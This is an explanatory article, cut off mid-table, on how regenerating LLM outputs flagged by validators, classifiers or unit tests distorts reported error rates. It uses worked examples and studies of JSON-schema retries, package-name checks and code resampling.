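# Error rates of AI systems that regenerate flagged outputs: what regeneration hides and how to report it

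## How regenerating flagged answers changes an error rate

Many systems built on large language models use software to check each output before the user sees it. The software may check the output's format, run generated code against tests, or have a second model judge the output. If the output fails, the system discards it and generates another, and the user sees the one that passed. This method is easy to build and often works well, but it changes what an error rate measures, because a rate calculated from the answers users receive leaves out the discarded ones.

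People can reasonably disagree about whether omitting the discarded drafts matters. Someone who uses a coding assistant cares about the code it delivers, and a bad draft that the system caught and replaced only delayed her by a few seconds. Someone who plans to run the same model with a weaker check, or on tasks where no check exists, can better predict its errors from its first attempts, because an error rate computed after the discards understates how often the model errs. Both positions rest on the same arithmetic, which is simple when every task is equally hard but gives rather surprising results when some are harder than others.

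### The loop, step by step

1. Someone puts a task or question to the system. This is one request, however many tries the system needs to answer it.
2. The model generates an output, called an attempt. The first attempt is the one the model makes before any check or feedback.
3. A checker accepts the attempt or flags it. The checker can be a schema validator (a program that tests whether the output has the required fields), a set of unit tests, a classifier or a judge model. Many papers say "verifier".
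4. An accepted attempt goes to the user and the loop ends. After a flag, the system regenerates: it produces a new attempt for the same request. If a different model makes the new attempt, the regeneration is a fallback.
5. Most systems also set an attempt cap, the largest number of attempts they allow for one request. A request that reaches the cap without an accepted attempt is an exhausted request.

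Statisticians call this loop rejection sampling. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines its simplest form, which is to generate a complete string, run the checker on it, and repeat until the checker accepts. The paper's theory assumes that the checker never errs, so the loop's only drawback is the time it takes. In one example, the generator picks D binary digits at random and the checker accepts only the string of all zeros, so the loop needs 2^D complete strings on average, or 1,024 for ten digits.

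Real checkers make two kinds of error. A miss is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a correct attempt that it flags. Papers on resampling code usually call a miss a "false positive" because they treat a pass as the positive result. Readers who think of a checker as an alarm will expect "false positive" to mean a false alarm.

### When every request is equally hard

Take a system that receives 100 requests. Let e be the share of attempts that are wrong, s the share of wrong attempts that the checker catches, and f the false alarm rate, meaning the share of correct attempts that the checker flags. Set e = 10%, s = 80% and f = 5%. Assume for now that all requests are equally hard, that attempts are independent (the failure of one attempt does not change the odds for the next), and that there is no cap. Each attempt then has one of four fates:

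| | Checker accepts | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | 85.5% | 4.5% (false alarm) |
| Wrong attempt | 2% (miss) | 8% |

The right-hand column gives the flag rate, q:

q = es + (1 − e)f = 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%

All 100 requests get a first attempt. The checker flags 12.5 of them on average, so 12.5 requests get a second attempt, about 1.6 get a third, and so on. The mean number of attempts per request is 1 + q + q² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − q), here 1.143. In every round 2% of the attempts are misses that reach a user. Multiplying that 2% by the mean number of attempts gives the share of requests that end in a wrong answer:

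delivered error rate = e(1 − s)/(1 − q) = 2% / 87.5% = 2.29%

The 100 requests take 114.3 attempts, of which 11.4 are wrong. Users receive 2.3 of the wrong ones and the system discards the other 9.1. It also discards 5.1 correct attempts because of false alarms.

This run gives at least three different error rates. The first-attempt error rate divides wrong first attempts by all requests, and is 10%. The delivered error rate divides wrong outputs handed to users by the requests that received an output, and is 2.29%. The per-attempt failure rate divides failed attempts by all attempts, including retries, and is 11.4 out of 114.3, or 10%. The first and third rates match only because all requests are assumed to be equally hard.

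Both formulas are standard. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives them for one fixed request, in terms of accuracy instead of error. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the same result in a form that is easier to calculate mentally. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − f)/(1 − s), the rate at which the checker passes correct answers divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Here the odds before checking are 9 to 1 and the multiplier is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so the odds after acceptance are 42.75 to 1, an error rate of 2.29%. The multiplier depends only on the quality of the checker, so allowing more attempts does not increase it.

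If the system is capped at three attempts, the chance that the checker flags all three is q³ = 0.2%, about one request in 500. The delivered error rate stays at 2.29%, since an answer accepted on the third attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. Researchers differ in how they treat requests with no accepted answer after the last attempt. Aksu's model counts these as abstentions and excludes them from the accuracy figure. Dorner and colleagues, who cap their large-scale experiments at 25 attempts, return an empty output and count it as wrong. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, allow ten attempts and keep the last one if the checker has accepted none.

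In the example, the three conventions give similar error rates of 2.29%, 2.48% and 2.41%. With a cap of one, they give 2.29%, 14.5% and 10%. The delivered error rate defined above follows the first convention, so it should be reported with the number of exhausted requests.

### When some requests are harder than others

The assumption that all problems are equally hard is badly wrong for real tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten independent tries would produce at least one correct solution on 96% of the problems. Calculating from each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra tries rarely help on those problems and are mostly unnecessary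 on the easy ones.

The same thing happens to an error rate. Keep the checker as it was, with s = 80% and f = 5%, and split the 100 requests into 90 easy ones, on which the model is wrong 2% of the time, and 10 hard ones, on which it is wrong 82% of the time. The average is still 10%. The checker flags 6.5% of the attempts on easy requests and 66.5% of the attempts on hard ones, which averages to 12.5% on first attempts, as before. Yet the outcome is quite different:

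| Per 100 requests, no cap | All equally hard | 90 easy, 10 hard |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate on first attempts | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Attempts | 114.3 | 126.1 |
| Wrong attempts discarded | 9.1 | 21.1 |
| Wrong answers delivered | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Delivered error rate | 2.29% | 5.28% |
| Per-attempt failure rate | 10% | 20.9% |

The delivered error rate more than doubles, even though the average model performance and the checker are the same. The extra errors come from hard requests. Each attempt at a hard request has a 17.1% chance of producing a correct answer that the checker accepts and a 16.4% chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts. Otherwise the checker flags the answer and the system tries again. With no cap on attempts, this continues until the checker accepts an answer. Because the two chances are nearly equal, hard requests end up wrong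 about 49% of the time. Easy requests end up wrong 0.43% of the time, so the average over 90 easy and 10 hard requests is 5.28%.

The correct calculation applies the formula to each kind of request and then averages the results. An analyst who has only overall rates can only put the average e into the formula once, which gives an incorrect result of 2.29%.

Attempts on any single request are still independent in this example, but the mix of requests changes with each retry. Hard requests make up 10% of the traffic, 53% of the requests that get a second attempt, and 92% of those that get a third. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) build this kind of model, with an easy and a hard type of task, and update the probability that a task is hard after every flag. In experiments on coding tasks, they also found that misses became more common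 at higher attempt counts.

The paper's model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, is a useful check that the effect does not depend on conveniently chosen numbers. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with 13% of attempts wrong, and 42% are hard, with 87% wrong. The checker catches 75% of wrong attempts and never flags a correct one. One flag therefore raises the probability that a task is hard from 42% to 83%. Under unlimited regeneration, the formula with averaged rates predicts a delivered error rate of 16.5%. Calculating the rate separately for easy and hard tasks and then taking the weighted average gives 28.4%.

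In the extreme case, the model cannot answer a request at all. Then e = 100%, every accepted attempt is a miss, and a better checker only delays the wrong answer. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated many requests sharing a budget that averaged 16 attempts per request, on workloads where the model rarely succeeds. A request left the pool once an attempt was accepted, whether the answer was right or wrong. With a checker that accepted just 5% of wrong attempts, most of the requests the model could not answer received a wrong answer. This is to be expected, since the probability of accepting at least one of 16 wrong attempts is 56% when each has a 5% chance of acceptance. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same process in the selection of training data, where heavy sampling acts as a "probability amplifier" for solutions that pass the check, correct or not.

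Regeneration can still be worthwhile, but it helps mostly where the model was already nearly right. If a system keeps regenerating until every request has an answer, some of those answers will be wrong.

### Dropping flagged requests is a different operation

A system or an evaluator can also leave a flagged request unanswered and exclude it from the count. The error rate among the remaining requests is then 2.29%, whether or not the requests are equally hard.

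This is because dropping uses only each request's first attempt. Of 100 first attempts, the checker accepts 87.5, and 2 of those are wrong. Both numbers depend only on the average error rate, so the mix of difficulty doesn't change them. The mix does affect which requests are dropped. In the case with easy and hard requests, 6.65 of the 10 hard requests are dropped, so hard requests fall from 10% of the total to under 4% of what remains. The error rate is low partly because the remaining requests are easier.

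Regeneration puts the flagged requests back into the error rate. Of the 12.5 requests that the checker flagged on the first attempt, 3.3 end in a wrong answer, an error rate of 26%, compared with 2.29% for the requests that passed the first time. When all requests are equally hard, both groups have an error rate of 2.29%, which is the only reason that regenerating flagged answers and removing them give the same overall error rate in that case.

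An attempt cap lies between the two. A cap of one is simply dropping, and each further attempt moves the system toward unlimited regeneration:

| Attempt cap | Equally hard: delivered error rate | Equally hard: exhausted requests | Easy and hard: delivered error rate | Easy and hard: exhausted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dropping) | 2.29% | 12.5% | 2.29% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2.29% | 1.6% | 3.27% | 4.8% |
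| 3 | 2.29% | 0.2% | 3.96% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 2.29% | about 0% | 5.21% | 0.2% |
| None | 2.29% | 0% | 5.28% | 0% |

With a cap of three, the share of exhausted requests is fifteen times as large in the mixed case as in the equal-difficulty case. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the general pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any one problem, the chance that k independent tries all fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over many problems, that chance can shrink far more slowly, because a small fraction of very hard problems comes to account for most of the average. Someone who extrapolates from the equal-difficulty formula will therefore expect the share of exhausted requests to fall much faster than it does as the cap rises.

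The better policy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the mixed case, unlimited regeneration gives 94.7 correct answers and 5.3 wrong ones per 100 requests. Dropping flagged answers gives 85.5 correct and 2 wrong, and leaves 12.5 requests unanswered. Regeneration thus adds 9.2 correct answers and 3.3 wrong ones, which is a good trade for drafting an email but perhaps a poor one for a drug dose. For this reason, Aksu separates coverage, the probability that the system commits to an answer, from reliability, the probability that a committed answer is right. A system can raise its reliability just by refusing hard requests.

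Confusing dropping flagged answers with regenerating them can lead to overestimating the gain from regeneration. Lu and colleagues propose verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the model's unaided accuracy. They argue that verifier gain predicts the benefit of resampling until acceptance and can be estimated from a single round of checking. However, a single round pooled over all problems measures the effect of dropping. In the mixed case, it would predict a gain of 7.7 percentage points, while the actual gain from unlimited regeneration is 4.7.

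Lu and colleagues tested the measure against actual resampling on 144 pairings of a model with a checker, and found a correlation that grew stronger between three and ten attempts. That is decent evidence that verifier gain ranks pairings correctly. But a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted gains are the right size, because a measure that overstated every gain by the same proportion would correlate perfectly.

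### Why the flag rate cannot settle it

With a fixed checker, the flag rate on first attempts rises linearly with the error rate of each request, so it depends only on the average error rate. If a company reports a 12.5% flag rate and its average error rate is 10%, any other mix of easy and hard requests with the same average would produce the same flag rate. The delivered error rate after regeneration rises more steeply the harder the requests are, so it also depends heavily on the mix, and readers can't work it out from the flag rate alone.

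The flag rate on second attempts is more informative. When all requests are equally hard, the checker flags 12.5% of second attempts, the same share as first attempts. In the mixed case, it flags 38.4% of second attempts. A jump like this shows that the checker is more likely to flag some requests than others.

Flagged requests are not necessarily hard, because the checker may be at fault. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for checkers that AI models write to grade agents' tasks, found that between 88% and 96% of false alarms came from checkers that rejected every test case on their task, whether good or bad. A request with such a checker will be flagged on every attempt until it reaches the cap, even if every attempt is correct. If the 5% false alarm rate in the worked example came entirely from such checkers, affecting 5% of the requests, a cap of three would leave about 5% of requests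 without an answer, whereas the simple formula predicts 0.2%. Distinguishing a hard request from a broken checker requires finding out which attempts were actually wrong, for instance by auditing a sample of them.

The checker's catch rate may also vary from request to request. Iyengar found that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rates at which judge models accepted correct and wrong answers both varied with question difficulty. He then forecast the accuracy gain from replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine. With four candidate answers per question, the forecast gain was 3.7 percentage points when he pooled acceptance rates across questions and 1.2 when he used each question's own rates. The measured gain was 1.2. Even careful estimates of s and f can therefore be misleading if they are averaged over all requests.

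The remaining assumption is that attempts are independent, and many deployed systems deliberately break it by showing the model the error message from the failed attempt or passing the request to another model. Bae notes that retries with feedback fall outside the independent-attempts model, though a whole procedure of drafting and self-correction can count as a single attempt if the system runs it afresh each time. With feedback, the second attempt has its own error rate, which may well be lower because the model has information about what went wrong. The catch rate can also change, because the model may fix only what the checker flagged and leave the underlying mistake in place. The formulas then need a separate e, s and f for each round, and these values have to be measured.

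### What drops out of the record

A reader who sees only delivered outputs can lose three separate pieces of information, and they do not all come back together.

The most basic fact that regeneration can hide is that a failure occurred. In the worked example, the checker catches 8 wrong first attempts per 100 requests, and nearly all of those requests then get a correct answer. If the system overwrites the failed attempts, these corrected requests look identical to ones answered correctly the first time. Losing that record may be acceptable for common, mild errors. But a rare and serious error, such as generated code that would have deleted a user's files, is an important finding even if the model produced it only once.

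A note that "some outputs were regenerated" shows that failures happened but not how many. The two cases above have the same first-attempt error rate, but 9.1 wrong attempts are discarded per 100 requests in the first and 21.1 in the second. A full count of attempts isn't enough on its own either, because hard requests generate more attempts and so weigh more heavily in the total. In the mixed case, 20.9% of all attempts fail, which is twice the first-attempt error rate. Reporting that figure as the model's error rate would overstate how often the model fails on a new request, whereas the delivered rate can understate it.

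Finally, even complete totals can hide which requests failed. In the mixed case, a tenth of the requests account for 76% of the retries and 93% of the wrong answers delivered. If these hard requests were the ones written in a particular language, people who write in that language would get a wrong answer half the time, while the published delivered error rate would be about 5%. Even accurate counts of flags and retries would not reveal this; only a record that links each attempt to its request would.

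## Retrying until the output fits the required format

When a program has to read a model's answer, the answer needs a fixed format, often JSON, which organizes text into named fields and values. The developer writes a schema that lists the required fields and sets rules such as a maximum length. Models often break these rules. Instructor is a Python library that automates retries. Its guide *Retry Mechanisms* describes the usual method, in which the library catches the validation error, adds it to the prompt and asks the model again.

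Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, logged every attempt in such a loop and linked each one to its request. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and six of them also answered FinanceBench questions about company finances. Each run took one question through three steps: the model identified the people, places and organisations involved, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema, which the prompt stated in full apart from one minor rule. If an output failed validation, the software appended the error and prompted the model again, up to three more times. Each step is therefore a request with an attempt cap of four, and the run ended if a step reached the cap without a valid output.

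The main analysis covers 973 runs and 3,997 attempts. Verma wrote the schemas and used the first questions in each set instead of a random sample, so other schemas or questions could give quite different rates. Every retry included the error message, so the study cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying again. Verma also checked only the format of the outputs, not whether the answers were right.

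### Four failure rates from the same logs

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, had by far the most trouble with the format. Its logs give four very different failure rates:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Other eight models | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts that failed | 475 of 475 (100%) | 229 of 2,421 (9.5%) | 704 of 2,896 (24.3%) |
| All attempts that failed | 878 of 1,329 (66.1%) | 248 of 2,668 (9.3%) | 1,126 of 3,997 (28.2%) |
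| Steps never resolved | 24 of 475 (5.1%) | 1 of 2,421 (0.04%) | 25 of 2,896 (0.9%) |
| Runs not completed | 24 of 166 (14.5%) | 1 of 807 (0.1%) | 25 of 973 (2.6%) |
| Attempts per completed run | 9.36 | 3.31 | 4.22 |

None of Haiku's first attempts was valid, yet it completed 142 of its 166 runs. The 24 unresolved steps were 5.1% of all steps, but each ended a different run, so 14.5% of runs were unfinished. The last row shows the total number of attempts, including those in unfinished runs, per completed run. A run without failures takes three attempts, so Haiku needed about three times the minimum.

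The software passes on only valid outputs, so the delivered error rate for format is 0% for every model. The table therefore omits this fifth rate.

Across all models, 75.7% of first attempts were valid and 948 of 973 runs finished. These pooled figures are much better than Haiku's, but they don't describe any model in the study very well, because Haiku accounts for 78% of all failed attempts and 24 of the 25 unfinished runs.

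### Why the per-attempt rate depends on the retry policy

Haiku's 66.1% may look like a property of the model, but it depends on how many retries the developer allows. Cutting off the same logs after one, two or three attempts per step shows this:

| Attempt cap | Attempts made | Attempts that failed | Steps without a valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 950 | 74.7% | 49.5% |
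| 3 | 1,185 | 72.1% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 1,329 | 66.1% | 5.1% |

These figures are approximate, because fewer runs would have reached the later steps under a lower cap. Still, raising the cap from two to four would lower the per-attempt failure rate by almost nine percentage points with no change to the model. The rate falls because it mixes first attempts, all of which failed, with retries, of which 47% failed.

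Retries can also raise the rate, as in the earlier example with easy and hard requests. Useful feedback lowers the rate and an accumulation of hard requests raises it, so the direction of a change is weak evidence about the model. The first-attempt rate doesn't have this problem when each request stands alone. In a chain of steps, even first attempts at the later steps are a somewhat selected sample, because a run reaches those steps only if it got through the earlier ones.

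Pooling several models adds another distortion. Counting all attempts instead of only first attempts lowers Haiku's failure rate from 100% to 66.1% and the combined rate of the other eight models from 9.5% to 9.3%, yet the pooled rate rises from 24.3% to 28.2%. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because Haiku made 16% of the first attempts but 33% of all attempts, so its failure rate counts about twice as much in the pooled rate for all attempts.

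Even the number of attempts can be uncertain. The software a developer uses to call a vendor's model may retry failed calls automatically, and Instructor does not include those retries in its count. Instructor's documentation advises developers to record a missing count as unknown, not zero.

### Errors concealed beneath other errors

All of Haiku's first attempts failed with a parsing error because the model put its JSON inside a code fence (the marks that set off a block of code in formatted text), despite an instruction in the prompt not to. The validator could not parse the fenced JSON, so it never checked the fields inside.

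Verma removed the fences from all 681 fenced outputs in the main analysis and validated them again. Only 48.0% passed. The rest broke at least one other rule, nearly always a length limit.

With the code fences removed, 261 of Haiku's 475 first attempts (55%) are valid. The first-attempt validity rate of 0% is therefore far too low for a developer who would add a few lines of code to strip the fences. The other 45% are still invalid, so code fences don't explain all the failures.

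All 24 of Haiku's unresolved steps came from that 45%. In each, the text inside the code fence on the first attempt exceeded the same length limit as the final attempt. In 23 of the 24, the model used two attempts before it dropped the fence. The validator could report the length problem only after that, when one attempt remained. In a log that kept only the first error of each request, all 24 failures would wrongly appear to be caused by code fences.

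Verma suggests that the software should strip the fence, validate what is inside and put any resulting error in the first retry message. The study did not test this, but its logs offer some indirect support. Haiku failed 144 third attempts, all on length and without a fence, so the error message could report the length problem. The fourth attempt was valid in 120 of these cases, though another try without the message might also have worked.

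Concealed errors can also distort a comparison between prompts. When Verma gave Haiku a prompt with examples of correct and incorrect formatting, fenced outputs fell from 49.0% to 25.0% of attempts on HotpotQA, while recorded length violations rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. The recorded rate rose because fences hid fewer violations. With the hidden violations included, the rate barely changed, from 37.8% to 36.9%. The two groups were not matched by question, so they can't show which prompt is better.

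### What an exact check guarantees

There is a good case for ignoring discarded attempts when the check is exact. A validator applies written rules without error, so a malformed output never reaches the user and only adds time and expense. For the eight models other than Haiku, the extra cost was about 10%, and 806 of 807 runs finished.

Many of the failures were trivial as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed on length, for example by writing notes of 251 to 315 characters when the limit was 250. When Verma rechecked the same 178 outputs against looser limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. Users lose very little by never seeing a note that was a few words too long.

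Researchers who want to measure something other than format often keep format errors out of their main results. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tests whether models can produce random values that follow a given distribution. It allows five retries in a row for a malformed output and then skips that run. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026), which tests models on ordering course material, never retries. It excludes invalid outputs from its performance averages but counts them in a separate validity rate. Of its 799 responses, 7 were invalid.

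The case is stronger when the check covers most of what the user wants. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write specifications and proof annotations for 110 programs. The programs are in Dafny, whose verifier checks whether code provably meets its specification. The models solved 47.3% of the programs on the first attempt and 98.2% within eight, using the verifier's errors as feedback. The resulting specifications were logically equivalent to expert-written ones for 96.4% of the programs. A pass therefore nearly always meant a good result, and the failed first attempts matter mainly for cost.

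An output can satisfy every rule in a schema and still contain wrong information. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including one from the authors' own company, on extracting facts from documents into JSON. On text, GPT-5.4 met the schema 99.97% of the time but got every field right in only 48.6% of cases, in an average that gives complex schemas more weight. The scoring is strict and counts "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American", so the true share of fully correct outputs is probably higher than 48.6%, but it is unlikely to be close to 99.97%.

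Retrying until the output fits the required format does not close this gap. If right and wrong answers fit the schema equally often, accepting only those that fit leaves the proportion of right answers unchanged.

Retrying with feedback can even create an error. In an example from the Instructor library's guide, the input gives a pen's price as −5, but the schema requires a positive price. If the model copies the price correctly, the check rejects it and the library tells the model to fix it. Any price that passes must differ from the one in the input. The negative price is presumably a mistake that a person should look at, but the retry hides it by substituting a plausible price that nobody supplied.

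Some vendors now offer a mode that forces the output to fit the schema as the model writes. Anthropic promises in its developer page *Structured outputs* that schema violations will need no retries, with exceptions such as refusals and outputs cut off at the token limit. However, the mode does not support limits on the length of a text field, the kind of rule behind all of Haiku's unresolved steps. Developers who need such a limit still have to check it themselves.

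Forcing the format can also make the content worse, at least for very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar bookings. Every output fitted the schema, whether the prompt asked for the format or the software enforced it. But the share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with enforcement, mostly because the model got the length of the meeting wrong, in one case booking 180 minutes instead of 30. A log of format failures would be empty in both cases. The effect may not extend to larger models. Singh and colleagues tried enforcement on three and found that the accuracy of the extracted values changed by at most about three percentage points.

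### Retrying when the model invents package names

Retries are harder to interpret when the checker has to make a judgement. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a retry loop meant to address a security problem in AI-written code. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register an invented name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and wait for someone to install it. The checker looks up every package name on PyPI. If the name exists, a classifier uses the name and its PyPI record to judge whether the package is genuine. When the checker flags a package, the system retries once with more random sampling, and then falls back to a larger model.

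| Stage | Prompts | Clean code |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, Llama 3.1 8B | 300 | 186 (62.0%) |
| Retry, same model | 114 | 28 (24.6%) |
| Fallback, Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 14 (16.5%) |
| Whole system | 300 | 228 (76.0%) |

The retry produced clean code for 28 of the 114 flagged prompts, compared with about 71 expected if all prompts had been equally hard. That left 86 prompts, and a rate limit prevented one of the fallback runs. Of the 300 prompts, 105 were written to provoke invented names, and prompts like these tend to fail repeatedly. The larger model also comes from the same family as the smaller one and often invented the same names. The mix of prompts makes both totals a poor guide to everyday coding. On the 20 data engineering prompts, for example, the first model always produced clean code within its two attempts.

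"Clean" also means only that the checker raised no flag. Half of the flagged names exist on PyPI, and some of those flags are probably false alarms. The name "pil" accounts for 36 of the 179 flags, but correct programs import the image library Pillow under the name PIL. The checker could also miss a malicious package with a convincing PyPI record, but the authors did not test this.

An early version of the system failed to get clean code from the first model on 79% of prompts, compared with 28.7% in the final version. Raj and Sahu describe this in their conclusion as a reduction from an "unmitigated" rate, but in their analysis they attribute the drop mainly to better handling of package names. The early checker had flagged ordinary words such as "github" as invented packages.

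## Resampling code until it passes the tests

A schema validator applies its rules exactly, but unit tests check a program on only a few inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. A system that regenerates code until the tests pass will therefore deliver some faulty programs, and the number depends partly on how many attempts it makes.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. They argued that higher coverage translates directly into better performance when tests can automatically pick out the successful attempt. Stroebl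 and colleagues replied later that year that this argument fails when the tests let wrong programs through.

### Short tests and long tests

HumanEval and MBPP (a collection of basic Python tasks) come with a short set of tests for each task. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the short sets as the checker and the larger sets to decide whether an accepted program was correct. They tested models that are now outdated: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command family, Code Llama and several older ones. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. For the weak Command Light model, they collected 1,000 per task on HumanEval+ because so many tasks had no passing program.

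A typical miss came from a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted each number to an integer, turning 2.5 into 2. The program passed because the short tests contained only integers. Other misses crashed on empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones. The misses also tended to be worse code in other ways. For instance, they followed instructions about naming and comments less closely.

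The longer tests aren't perfect either. Fourteen HumanEval+ tasks and 57 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks were dropped, including 28 where the longer tests rejected every program that had passed the short ones, whichever model wrote it. Some remaining tasks are ambiguous about edge cases, so a few programs counted as wrong are arguably correct. Long test suites can also miss errors. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), the official judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site, rejected four of 216 repaired programs that had passed a benchmark's tests.

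### Why more attempts cannot fix a wrong acceptance

On any one task, a program that passes the tests on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first, as in the earlier example with equally hard requests. More attempts only raise the chance that some program passes. Iyengar writes the probability of submitting a correct program as the chance that at least one attempt passes, multiplied by the share of passing programs that are correct. As attempts increase, the first factor approaches 1, so the probability approaches the second factor but never exceeds it.

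Averaging these ceilings over all tasks gives the best accuracy a model can reach with unlimited attempts. A weak model can therefore never match one attempt by a strong model if

first-attempt accuracy of the strong model > share of right programs among the weak model's accepted ones

where the right-hand side is the average over tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had lower ceilings on both benchmarks, and that in many cases the ceiling lay below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks they kept, fewer than 90% of passing programs were right. The ceiling thus belongs to the pairing of a model with a set of tests, and better tests would raise it.

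Iyengar repeated the analysis on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and found that false positive rates rise with a model's capability. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because his rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas the ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is wrong half the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. Then 10 of every 60 accepted programs are wrong, or 17%. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 40% of its wrong programs pass, only 4 of every 94 accepted programs are wrong, or 4%. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's errors, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

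### How many attempts are worth making

Easy tasks leave the pool first, so misses become more common as attempts increase. Stroebl and colleagues measured how this affects the value of resampling. They gave one point for a right program, deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong one, and gave zero when no program passed. They then replayed their 200 HumanEval attempts per task in 1,000 random orders, for every limit on attempts up to 200.

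When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. These results don't include the cost of computation.

These caps come from comparing the harm of accepting a wrong program with the benefit of accepting a right one. If the harm is c times the benefit, another attempt is worthwhile only while wrong programs make up less than 1/(1 + c) of those accepted on that attempt. This threshold is 20% for c = 4 and 50% for c = 1. In the paper's two-difficulty model of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong programs is 16.5% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third, so a user with c = 4 should stop after one attempt and a user with c = 1 after two.

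Real models varied more than this suggests. The share of misses rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore use many more attempts when errors did little harm. The paper offers no explanation for the difference and no evidence about the value of c in any actual deployment. If a wrong program is no worse than no program, extra attempts never hurt, since Iyengar's product can only grow with the number of attempts.

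### When the same tests check and score

Had Stroebl and colleagues used the short tests both to accept programs and to score them, they would have found no misses at all. Every accepted program passes by definition. Their model of Llama 3.1 8B shows how much this would hide:

| Attempt cap | Tasks solved, by the short tests | Tasks really solved | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 55.9% | 16.5% |
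| 5 | 95.0% | 69.8% | 26.6% |
| None | 100% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

Resampling improves performance here by almost 16 percentage points, but on the short tests the gain would appear to be 33. These tests overstate the model's performance slightly on the first attempt and much more after regeneration, so the error is largest in the comparison a developer would use to decide whether resampling works.

The coverage figures that Brown and colleagues report for SWE-bench Lite and CodeContests have this problem, because the tests that would select a program also decide whether it counts as solved. Their results on MATH show the effect of separating selection from scoring. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, judged by the answer key, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When answers were chosen without the key, by majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers),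 the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) retries failed MBPP+ programs up to eight times, uses the same tests to decide when to retry and what counts as solved, and labels the result "pass@1". Readers usually take that term to mean success on a single attempt, so anyone who read these figures as first-attempt accuracy would be badly misled. The shared tests do less harm in this case because the study's purpose is to compare ways of retrying.

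### Tests that models write themselves

These experiments used the same human-written tests for every model, and a correct program always passed. A deployed coding system often has to write its own tests, so the tests may differ between models and may reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues thought this might widen the gap between models, but they did not test it.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) offers some evidence on misses. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 code changes that passed model-generated tests (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. The weaker model did worse again, but here switching models changed the tests as well as the code, so either could explain the difference.

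*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined test suites that newer models wrote from a specification alone. It ran each suite on a correct program by a human and on wrong programs for the same request:

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed wrong programs | Repositories with wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
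| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

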